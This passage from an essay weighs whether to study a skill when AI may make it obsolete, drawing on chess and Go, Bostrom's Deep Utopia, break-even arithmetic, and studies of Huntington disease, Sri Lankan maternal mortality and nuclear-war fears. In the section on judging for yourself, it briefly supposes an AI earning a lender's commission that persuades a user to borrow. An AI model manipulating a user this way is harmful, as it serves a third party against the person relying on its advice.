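Ruth could enjoy learning Portuguese from the first week, and if AI ended the demand for translators during her last term, she would already have enjoyed the earlier ones. But it might take her years to read a Portuguese novel with ease. The pleasure of being good at something comes later, as higher pay does, and a disaster could happen before she gets to enjoy it.

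But the pleasure of mastery may outlast the higher pay, which stops at the obsolescence date. Ruth would lose her clients to a program that translated better than any human, but she could still read the novel. She could also enjoy it in a world of plenty, where extra pay would be worth almost nothing to her.

She should count only the enjoyment she wouldn't otherwise have had. If she would learn Portuguese in the evenings anyway, that means the extra enjoyment of taking the degree, minus any dread of the exams.

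### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess has the longest record of what people do with a skill once machines surpass them. World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and far more people seem to play now than then. David Averre's *Chess is booming* (2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and has more than 277 million today. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 20 per account counting both players, though many accounts are probably idle. People play about 90 million games a month on Lichess, another chess site, according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026).

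Averre credits the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. So AI doesn't explain the boom, but its superiority at chess clearly didn't put people off. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes some sadness among players, but says that most reacted positively and that the publicity brought much new interest in the game.

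The evidence on professional income is much thinner. Leading Go professionals earn more than $100,000 in prize money, according to *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025). Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in (2026), lists a first prize of 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for a women's tournament held in China this December. These figures show that a few people can still earn well from Go, but not whether the typical professional earns more or less than before AlphaGo. Averre writes that few games are both as popular worldwide and as commercially underdeveloped as chess. Chess has gained millions of new players, but it still isn't a good way for many people to earn a living.

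People have become better at Go since machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Move quality improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and clearly afterward. It also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from the program's choice, so players hadn't simply memorized its answers.

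Professional Go players also keep more fights open at once, in positions where a move in one corner can affect several others. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports this change in games from 1980 to 2026. It began after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weaker than the best human players, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it.

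Chess players seem to have improved widely without changing their relative standing. A much stronger version of a free chess program came out in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports that the share of tournament games ending in a draw rose from about 24 to 28 percent by the end of 2021. Strong players draw more often than weak ones, and players rated 2000 came to draw about as often as players rated 2144 had before. Ratings hardly moved, because they measure players against each other. The pandemic happened at the same time, and the researchers couldn't see who had used the program, so the cause is uncertain. But if everyone did improve together, a player could have studied hard and become much better without winning more prize money.

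Some Go players think the game has lost something. The forum user towforce (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, says he learned Go as an art. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says. Openings have become more alike. Choi and colleagues found that the four most common opening patterns in professional play made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent once players could train with AI.

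Copying is harder to show in the rest of the game. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. In the data that go back to 1950, however, about 40 percent of all moves matched the program's choice. The two figures may count different parts of the game, but a match rate alone does little to show that a player is copying.

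The loss also seems to be greatest among the best players. The top tenth of Go professionals relied on a few openings more than the bottom tenth did, and up to 65 to 75 percent of elite chess games end in a draw, partly because both sides prepare with engines. Someone who plays for fun on a phone has few of these problems.

Chess and Go are favorable cases, since people always played them for fun and fans want to watch humans compete. Few people did long division for fun after pocket calculators appeared. Ruth would have to ask whether she enjoys translating itself, as players enjoy chess, or does it only for the result, as most people did long division.

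### When nobody needs the work

Part of the satisfaction in a skill comes from being useful. People still earn wages in Restrepo's model of the economy after AGI, but he ends his paper by describing a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all workers stopped today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed." He is writing about the economy as a whole, which wouldn't change noticeably if Ruth alone stopped working now. Her friends and family would miss her both now and after AGI, but perhaps not because of her translations.

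The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks what people would live for if superintelligence went well and nobody needed to make an effort for any practical purpose. Losing paid work troubles him relatively little. Bayesian Investor's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), highlights his examples of retirement and childhood, when people go without jobs and nobody thinks they have failed. The Independent quotes Bostrom as wanting a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", starting with a new school curriculum. In such a culture, people might study more than they do now, but for different reasons.

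He finds it harder to say what people would do if AI could replace their effort even in their hobbies. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* describes one of Bostrom's examples, in which AI edits new knowledge and skills directly into people's brains. Ruth could have perfect Portuguese by the morning. Any lessons she had enjoyed would still seem worthwhile, even if years of dull vocabulary drills looked like a waste.

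She might also enjoy them less if she knew they had no use. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports Bostrom's argument that many activities people seem to value for their own sake, including learning, lose some of their appeal once they serve no purpose. If part of Ruth's pleasure in Portuguese comes from imagining the people she will help, she should expect to enjoy it less once AI can help them better.

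One of Bostrom's answers is that AI could set people challenges worth working on, just as the rules of chess already give players a goal that nobody needs them to reach. On one well-known theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if AI did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating good things might be enough for a meaningful life. If so, learning to appreciate them would still be worthwhile, and a student of literature would have an advantage over a student of bookkeeping. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom never says how to weigh rich experiences against lost meaning.

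Ruth can choose a degree without settling this. Brain editing would probably come well after AI had taken over most paid work. In the years between, she would be in something like early retirement, with time to use whatever she had learned.

### Judging for yourself

Some knowledge is useful because it lets people manage without AI, or at least notice when its advice is bad. Suppose Daniel asks an AI whether to take out a loan. As AI improves, it should make fewer unintentional mistakes. But if the company that runs it earns a commission from the lender, a more capable AI might only be better at persuading him to borrow. Daniel is safer if he can work out the interest himself.

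The same applies to public decisions. A voter who can't follow an argument about taxing AI companies has to take someone else's word for the conclusion, perhaps that of an AI built by one of those companies. In the lecture *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen (2026) argues that even if AI reasons better than you do, it can't decide for you what you, on reflection, take to be true or good. The computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira (2026), in *Will AI systems mostly amplify or erode human capacities?*, wants education to start with thinking itself.

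But if AI became honest and more accurate than any person, checking its advice might be as unnecessary as checking a pilot's decisions. Restrepo imagines an AI that uses vast compute to diagnose and treat illness, and asks whether you would keep sick children from it because it lacked a human touch. Parents who trusted their own judgment over such a system would probably harm their child. People already rely on surgeons whose work they can't assess, because licensing, courts and track records give them reasons to. Mike Linksvayer (2026), in *Whether AI ultimately expands or constrains human agency*, thinks the outcome depends less on the technology than on the quality of the institutions around it.

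Those institutions would still need some people who could tell whether an AI deserved trust, since asking the AI would not settle it. But they wouldn't need everyone, so this is a better argument for society to train enough experts than for Ruth to become one. Cappelen's argument applies to everyone and holds however good AI becomes, but working out what you value doesn't obviously require four years at a university. People can also do it by reading, talking to friends, or even arguing with an AI.

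Independent judgment is probably worth most while people use AI for important decisions but can't yet fully trust it. That period may already have begun, so someone who expects rapid progress has a reason to learn soon. Much of what Daniel needs, such as how to read a contract or question a statistic, takes weeks or months to learn. He would have to keep practicing, however, since even expert doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after their clinics had introduced it.

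### Learning in time to influence AI

Some people want to help make AI safe, or to stop a few companies or governments from using it to take power. For them, superintelligence is a deadline, because their work may be of little use afterward. But unlike higher pay, that work could affect whether the future brings plenty or disaster. Jeff Kaufman ignores these extreme futures when he saves for retirement, but they are what these people care about most.

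In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd explained why the deadline might come suddenly. Once AI can do AI research, he said, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers and might make five years' progress in one year. In the fastest of his three scenarios, AGI arrives by about 2030. In the medium one, obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, more computing power becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

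Some people argue for acting as if the fast scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for more. Todd thinks this suits people who are already established. A senior official has influence now and may not gain much more by waiting. A student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives in the fast scenario. Todd estimates that after ten years of working up through government, the same student might help 10 or even 100 times as much. He therefore advises most young people to plan for AGI arriving somewhat later, while still feeling some urgency.

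Whether long preparation is worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of having time to use it. Suppose Ruth could prepare for three months and then do one unit of useful work a year, or prepare for ten years and then do ten units a year. If she knew her chance to influence AI would end in eight years, the long route would achieve nothing. It would catch up with the short route only if the chance lasted a little over eleven years. If the chance might instead end in any year, with the same risk each time, the two routes would be equally good at a risk of about 24 percent a year, even though the median end date would then be only about three years away.

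At that risk, though, she would have less than a one in ten chance of finishing her preparation in time. The long route matches the short one on average only because it would achieve so much if she finished in time. The example also understates the value of the short route, since people improve on the job, and work done while few others are doing it may count for more. If each unit of the early work were worth twice as much, the long route would need a median of just over four years to match the short one.

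Todd says many useful jobs don't take long to prepare for. Organizations that 80,000 Hours surveyed said they were short of people for management, hiring and accounting, and he sees a similar shortage in communications and policy. He thinks people can move into such roles within a couple of months. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed him, summarizes his plan as reading the essentials, taking a short course, asking organizations what would make you their best candidate in three months, and producing a piece of work to show them.

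The obvious objection to rushing into AI safety work is that newcomers won't know enough to help. Qureshi says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to take on one or two each quarter. Someone who has read for three months probably couldn't run one of them, and an experienced researcher would have to stop their own work to supervise. In policy, a confident beginner could give officials bad advice. Jurković, who cut back his courses at Harvard to work on AI safety sooner, now wishes he had learned more statistics.

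Todd's own examples partly support the objection. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and worked on evidence-based policy before moving into AI ethics and then leading AI policy at a British think tank. People who moved into AI about ten years ago at 80,000 Hours' suggestion now often hold senior positions. Neither example shows what a newcomer could achieve by 2028.

The objection is much weaker for people who already have a skill that these organizations need. An accountant with ten years' experience already knows how to do accounts and only has to learn how a research nonprofit works, which might well take three months. Quick entry is more realistic for them than for Ruth, who is eighteen and has no profession. She could still try a short project before or during college, and might learn whether she is good at the work.

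### How far a small benefit moves the break-even point

Ruth can put a price on enjoyment or independence by asking how much pay she would give up for it. If she would give up 5 percent of the extra income a skill would bring, that comes to $1,500 a year for her degree. If Daniel would give up the same share, it comes to $200 a year for his full-time maintenance course. The table shows the highest yearly obsolescence risk at which the degree and the course would each still break even.

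| When the benefit comes | Ruth's degree | Daniel's course |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 11% | 27% |
| Only while studying | 11.4% | 27% |
| Only while the skill pays | 11.5% | 28% |
| For forty years after the training, whatever AI can do | 13% | 41% |

A benefit that ends with the lessons or the job makes little difference, but a lasting one makes more because Ruth discounts it only for interest, not for the risk that the skill becomes obsolete. A lasting benefit also gives her a reason to finish the degree even if the skill stops paying while she is a student, as long as she has at most about ten months left.

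Daniel's break-even point moves much further because his course costs so little. If he valued knowing how to repair machines at about $560 a year for forty years, the course would be worth its cost even if he expected no extra pay. Ruth would have to value her skill at about $7,300 a year.

These figures assume they both live to enjoy their skills. A lasting benefit of $1,500 a year is worth about $31,000 to Ruth today, but only about $18,000 if there is a 3 percent risk each year of a disaster that would end it. She might also get much of the benefit for less from an evening class or a free AI tutor.

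People easily exaggerate a benefit that nobody can check, especially if they already want to go to college. Before Ruth values this one at $7,300 a year, she should ask whether she would accept that much less pay every year until she was sixty-two for the pleasure of knowing what she had learned.

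## What do people do when they expect a short future?

Nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, but some people have had to decide what to learn when they had good reason to expect a short future. The closest test comes from families with Huntington disease, an inherited illness that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of thirty and fifty, there is no cure, and death follows about twenty years after onset. A child of one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation, and every carrier eventually falls ill unless they die of something else first.

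Since 1993, people at risk of Huntington's disease have been able to take a genetic test that shows whether they inherited it. Two students can grow up with the same risk until one learns that she can expect good health only until her mid-forties and the other learns that she can expect a normal life. Because chance decides which of them gets the bad news, a later difference in their education probably comes from what they learned about their future.

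### Students who got their test results

Oster and colleagues compared 114 people who had tested positive for the Huntington's disease mutation before the age of thirty with 36 who had tested negative. None of them had symptoms before thirty-five, so illness can't have kept them from studying. Thirty-six percent of those who tested positive completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66 percent of those who tested negative. The gap stayed at about 30 percentage points after they adjusted for age, sex, race and country, and it was similar when they compared members of the same family.

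Two checks support the result. Before taking the test, carriers and non-carriers had been about equally likely to finish high school. The two groups also had similar levels of education among people who took the test between thirty-five and forty-five, too late to affect most decisions about college.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from bad news discouraging people and how much from good news encouraging them. Carriers who tested young finished college about as often as at-risk people who had never taken the test, while non-carriers who tested young did so far more often. But people who choose to take the test tend to be better educated anyway, so later testers are a better comparison. Among people who tested later in life, carriers were 14 points more likely than untested people to have a degree, and non-carriers 21 points. Compared with these later testers, carriers who tested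 young were about 17 points less likely to have a degree, and non-carriers about 6 points more likely. That suggests the bad news had the larger effect, though with only 36 non-carriers the estimate is very rough.

The carriers also seem to have reacted more strongly than the lost earnings alone would justify. The researchers estimate that a degree adds about $330,000 to the present value of lifetime earnings for someone without the disease, and $267,000 for a carrier whose symptoms come late. That gain is about a fifth smaller, yet carriers were 45 percent less likely to finish a degree. Ruth's degree, too, would still be a good investment if it raised her earnings for only twenty years.

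Some carriers may have been too upset to study. Others may have wanted to spend their healthy years on something other than classes, which could be sensible even if it cost them money. Their behavior shows that people respond to a short future, but Ruth can't infer from it how much she should respond.

### Early symptoms and training for promotion

Most people at risk never take the test, so they learn they have the disease when symptoms begin. Oster and colleagues used the age when symptoms began to study a larger group. People whose symptoms began between seventeen and twenty-four were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people who had no symptoms by thirty, and 33 points less likely to finish. Those whose symptoms began between twenty-five and thirty were as likely to start as those without symptoms by thirty, but 14 points less likely to finish. In both groups, the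 gap in education appeared at about the time people learned they were ill.

Symptoms could also make studying harder, regardless of how long people expect to live. But scores on mental tests fell only slightly in the first few years of illness, and people with the disease reported depression about as often as people who had never been at risk.

Family life is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, Vazquez, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 14,392 people with an affected parent. After adjustment for other factors, those whose parent fell ill at forty-five or later had 2.35 times the odds of finishing upper secondary school of those whose parent fell ill before twenty-five. A sick parent may need care or lose a job, leaving a child with less time and money for school. Early illness also tends to run in families, so someone whose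 symptoms began at twenty-two may have had a harder childhood than someone whose symptoms began at fifty. The comparison of test results largely avoids this problem, because carriers and non-carriers grew up with the same kinds of parents.

Job training fell even more sharply than education. People whose symptoms began between twenty and thirty were 27 percentage points less likely to have trained for a promotion than those with no symptoms by forty. They were no less likely to have done other training, such as courses their job required. This part of the study covered only 235 people.

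The result is surprising, because a short future should affect a short course less than a long degree. The researchers estimate that early symptoms reduce the lifetime gain from a degree by 54 percent and the gain from a training course by 60 percent, a difference too small to explain the result. A better explanation may be that people also go to college for reasons other than pay. About 10 percent of those who fell ill youngest still completed a degree, though they had almost no time to profit from it, while the estimated rate of training for promotion in the youngest group was zero.

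Unlike someone training for a promotion, Daniel wants a skill he can take to any company with machines to repair. A promotion depends on an employer who expects the worker to stay, and an employer may hesitate to promote someone with visible symptoms.

Carriers cut back on other long-term investments too. Among people who had ever smoked, 62.5 percent of those who knew they carried the mutation still smoked, compared with 34.5 percent of those who knew they didn't. Quitting mainly prevents deaths later in life, and many carriers didn't expect to live that long.

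### How strong the response is

Economists often measure a response like this by its elasticity, the percentage change in what people do when something else changes by 1 percent. In a 2012 draft of Oster and colleagues' Huntington study, the elasticity of college completion with respect to healthy life expectancy was about 0.4. The abstract of the 2013 published version gives an elasticity of about 1.0 for college attendance.

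The gap between the two figures probably comes more from the method than from the different outcomes they describe. In the draft, early symptoms reduced attendance much less than completion, so switching to attendance should have lowered the figure. The draft's 0.4 comes from comparing people by when their symptoms began, while its comparison of test results gives 0.89 for the same outcome, close to the published figure. For job training, the draft's elasticity is 1.41.

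The predicted effect depends heavily on which elasticity is used. If healthy life expectancy halved, an elasticity of 0.4 would reduce the number of people finishing college by about a quarter, and an elasticity of 1.0 would reduce it by half. An elasticity of 1.41 would reduce the number training for promotion by more than 60 percent.

The response also varies with the time left, which a single elasticity doesn't show. When Oster and colleagues plotted college completion against healthy life expectancy, most of the drop came where life expectancy was shortest. Someone with ten healthy years left still had about a 30 percent chance of finishing college, and going from ten years to thirty made fairly little difference. That fits the calculation for Ruth's degree, in which the first ten or fifteen years of extra pay matter most. The young people who tested positive fit it less well, since they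 reacted strongly even though most could expect about twenty more healthy years.

By the draft's estimates, differences in life expectancy explain only about a tenth of the gap in college enrollment between countries and around 2 percent of the rise in American college completion since 1960. So even if people do respond to a shorter future, the effect could be hard to see in national figures, because costs, schools and family incomes are changing too.

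### People who would rather not know

Only 5 to 10 percent of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the test for it before they have symptoms, though the laboratory charges a few hundred dollars. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who hadn't taken the test. At regular visits, a clinician examined each person for signs of the disease and recorded how likely they were to have it, without telling them. The participants separately estimated their own chances.

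People were far too hopeful about their chances of having the disease. Among those whose clinician was at least 99 percent sure they had it, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance. People's estimates hardly changed as their signs of illness grew stronger.

Untested people also acted as if they were healthy. People who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they weren't, and more likely to make major changes to their finances. Untested people did both about as often as confirmed non-carriers, even when their symptoms implied a 90 percent risk. There were few confirmed carriers, however. The survey also didn't cover schooling, so it doesn't show whether untested students made decisions about college as if they were healthy.

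The researchers explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a good future. An untested person can choose a hopeful belief but then has to act on it. Suppose being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, being ill with the right plans is worth 0, and having the wrong plans costs *k* in either case. If looking forward counts for δ as much as what later happens, the person plans for good health as long as the true risk is below

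½ + δ(1 + *k*) / (4*k*).

If the person takes no pleasure in anticipation, δ is zero and they change plans when the risk reaches 50 percent. If δ is 0.5 and *k* is 0.8, they keep planning for good health until the risk reaches 78 percent. Someone in the model might refuse even a free test because it would end their hopeful belief.

Not everyone at risk avoids bad news to this extent. In a later version of the paper, Oster and colleagues cite studies suggesting that about 60 percent of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer take a genetic test. Unlike Huntington carriers, they can often do something to protect themselves. If that makes them more willing to get tested, students may also be more willing to think about an AI forecast when someone tells them what they could usefully learn.

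Ruth is more like the untested people than the tested ones, except that she has no test to take. She could find a hopeful forecast and stop reading, or find an alarming one and carry on as before. But people who act as if the future were normal aren't necessarily fooling themselves. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of illness still has to either retire or keep working, and can't divide the choice to match the odds. Similarly, Ruth could think there's an even chance that AI will make her degree worthless by the time she graduates and still be right to enroll.

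### Longer lives in Sri Lanka

People should also study more when they expect to live longer. In 1946 about 1.8 Sri Lankan mothers died for every 100 births, and women had five children on average, so their lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was around 9 percent. By 1953 better access to hospitals, ambulances, midwives and new drugs had helped cut the rate to 0.5 deaths per 100 births. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* examines whether girls' education then rose more than boys' in the districts where maternal death rates had fallen fastest.

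Boys are a useful comparison because they lived in the same districts and shared most other improvements, such as the fight against malaria, but couldn't die in childbirth. For girls, the change added about a year and a half of expected life between fifteen and sixty-five, or 4.1 percent. As a result, their literacy rose by about 1 percentage point, or 2.5 percent, and their schooling by 0.17 years, or 4 percent. Each 1 percent increase in expected life therefore raised literacy by about 0.6 percent and years of schooling by about 1 percent, which is within the range of the Huntington estimates.

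Girls might also have stayed in school because fewer of them had lost their mothers. To test this, the researchers assumed that no girl without a mother ever learned to read, and that losing a mother had no effect on boys' literacy. Even under this extreme assumption, orphanhood would explain only about half of the rise in literacy.

The evidence on years of schooling is weaker. The 1971 census lacked this information for many people, and the gaps weren't random. The uncorrected figures show no gain, and the 0.17-year gain appears only after a statistical correction that depends on strong assumptions. The census recorded everyone's literacy, but the whole comparison is based on nineteen districts. Without the two that had unusually high death rates, the literacy estimate becomes too imprecise to rule out chance.

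There are also no data on what Sri Lankan parents expected. They may well have noticed that far fewer women were dying, but they may also have wanted to educate their daughters for reasons that had little to do with how long the girls would live. Most of the girls were too young to decide for themselves, so the study is better evidence about parents planning for their children than about students like Ruth.

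### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Unlike Huntington disease and childbirth, nuclear war threatened almost everyone at once, as superintelligence might, and no test could show whether it would happen. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) proposed that the threat had made Americans save less, and suggested that it might also have reduced investment in human capital. Later studies measured saving but not schooling.

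According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Russett and Slemrod (1992), people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. This pattern appeared in telephone surveys in 1990 and held after the researchers allowed for many differences in background, income and outlook. The paper also reports that the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent by 1989.

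This is only a correlation between people. Someone who is anxious or short of money might both worry more about war and save less, and survey questions can measure only part of that. Finding that the same people saved more once they became less afraid would be better evidence.

Comparisons between countries have a different problem, which is that the countries can differ in ways a study doesn't measure. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. An effect that large is hard to believe. If only the extra tenth of the population who expected war saved less, and their incomes were average, each would have had to cut saving by 41 percent of income. Fear could also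 have been stronger among everyone else in those countries, but unmeasured differences between the countries seem a more likely explanation.

Slemrod (1986) also tracked American saving over time, and measured fear partly by the "doomsday" clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set according to how close they think the world is to disaster. Ordinary savers may have been more or less worried than the editors.

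If fear of war discouraged Americans from going to college, the effect was too small to stop enrollment from growing in the 1980s. People may still have been sincere when they told pollsters they expected a war. An even chance of war within ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.9 percent a year, below the 11 percent at which Ruth's degree breaks even. A student in 1983 could therefore have believed in that risk and still had good financial reasons to enroll. The college premium was also rising at the time, which could have hidden a small effect of fear.

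### Why AI may lead to different choices

People who expect to die young have less use for savings, and fear of war seems to have been associated with lower saving. Expecting to lose a job gives people more reason to save, so students who think AI will take their jobs but not kill them might save more and spend less on training.

A positive Huntington test also changes one person's prospects without changing the job market. If a carrier drops out of an engineering course, engineers' pay stays the same. But when thousands of students react to the same forecast about AI, they change the number of graduates and therefore the pay each can expect. So even if we knew exactly how carriers behave, we couldn't use that to predict the result for a whole generation.

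Ruth also has less reason to trust forecasts that disagree by decades than a carrier has to trust a laboratory result that is almost never wrong. If she responded to the earliest forecast as strongly as carriers respond to a test result, she would be treating a guess as almost certain.

### Students who have changed their plans

A few students have left university because of AI. The best known is Alice Blair, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill everyone before she could graduate. She then became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tries to reduce that risk. She therefore had urgent work to do as well as a reason to expect a short life, whereas a Huntington carrier has no comparable way to prevent the illness.

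Jurković and the person who advised numb89 against dropping out also changed their plans so that they could influence how AI develops, rather than to enjoy the time they had left. Cases like these get attention because they are unusual, so we can't tell from them how many students are changing course, or how many have stayed in class despite the same fears.

Enrollment figures cover far more people but don't record their reasons. At least three concerns could change what students do, and each should produce a different enrollment pattern.

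| Students' concern | Total enrollment | Choice of subject | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| They may die soon | Falls | Long courses lose students in every subject | Falls |
| AI may take their future jobs | Could rise or fall | Students leave the subjects AI threatens most | Probably rises |
| Jobs are scarce now | Usually rises | Students leave subjects whose recent graduates can't find work | Falls if incomes fall |

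Enrollment usually rises when jobs are scarce because students give up less pay by studying. For example, American college enrollment grew quickly during the recession that began in late 2007, though few people thought degrees had become more useful.

The National Student Clearinghouse reported that total college enrollment in the United States rose in fall 2025 while enrollment in computing fell. That pattern fits either of the other two concerns but not a widespread fear of death, which would give nursing students as much reason to leave college as computing students. Those two concerns are hard to tell apart in computing, where AI is improving fast and young people already struggle to find their first job. A student may leave the field because last year's graduates are unemployed, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

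Surveys that ask students whether AI has changed their plans can help, but people aren't always good at explaining their own decisions. Someone who was already finding programming dull might now give AI as the reason for leaving. It also matters whether a survey asks if students have considered changing subject or if they have changed, because considering it requires no commitment.

A randomized experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could randomly assign students to see an early forecast for AGI, a late one, or recent figures on graduate jobs. Any later differences between the groups would then come from the information. The Huntington test is close to a natural version of this experiment. To match it, researchers would have to check which courses students were taking a year or two later, since answers given minutes after reading an alarming forecast might not last until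 the next registration.

Even that experiment would miss what happens to graduates' pay when a whole generation changes course.

### When many students avoid the same subject

Suppose graduates in Ruth's subject earn $80,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for people without the degree, and employers want to hire 1,000 new graduates a year at that pay. Fear of AI then cuts the entering class to 700, but by the time those students graduate, AI has reduced the number employers want only to 900. If pay rises by half a percent for every 1 percent that the class falls short of that number, graduates will earn almost $89,000. The degree will then add nearly $39,000 a year to their pay instead of $30,000, even though AI has replaced some of the work.

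If AI instead reduced the number of jobs to 500, there would be 40 percent more graduates than jobs. With pay falling at the same rate, graduates would earn $64,000, only $14,000 more than they would without the degree. If nobody had been put off, the class of 1,000 would have been twice as large as employers needed, and pay would have fallen below what people earn without the degree.

Such swings can repeat, as they did in engineering. In 1976, Richard Freeman, who wrote *The Overeducated American*, also studied the supply of new American engineers. When starting salaries were high, more students chose engineering. When they graduated about four years later, salaries fell, so fewer students chose the field and engineers became scarce again. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

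The cycle depends on students assuming that today's salaries will last. In 2004 the economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found that engineering enrollment responded strongly to career prospects, but that students seemed to look further ahead than Freeman's model assumed. If students foresee a shortage, enough of them may enroll to prevent it. Ruth therefore can't count on a high salary just because other people are leaving her subject, especially if newspapers have already reported the coming shortage.

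Once AI can do the work, its cost also limits how much graduates can earn, even when they are scarce. In the example, if AI could replace a graduate for $60,000 a year, the degree would add at most $10,000, no matter how few people had studied the subject.

A small class can therefore help Ruth only while employers need people to do the work. She would benefit most if students left her subject well before AI could do that work, and least if they left because AI was about to take it over. She can't know which will happen, but she can look up how many students have started in the past few years. Most of the people who will compete with her for a first job are already enrolled or will enroll when she does.
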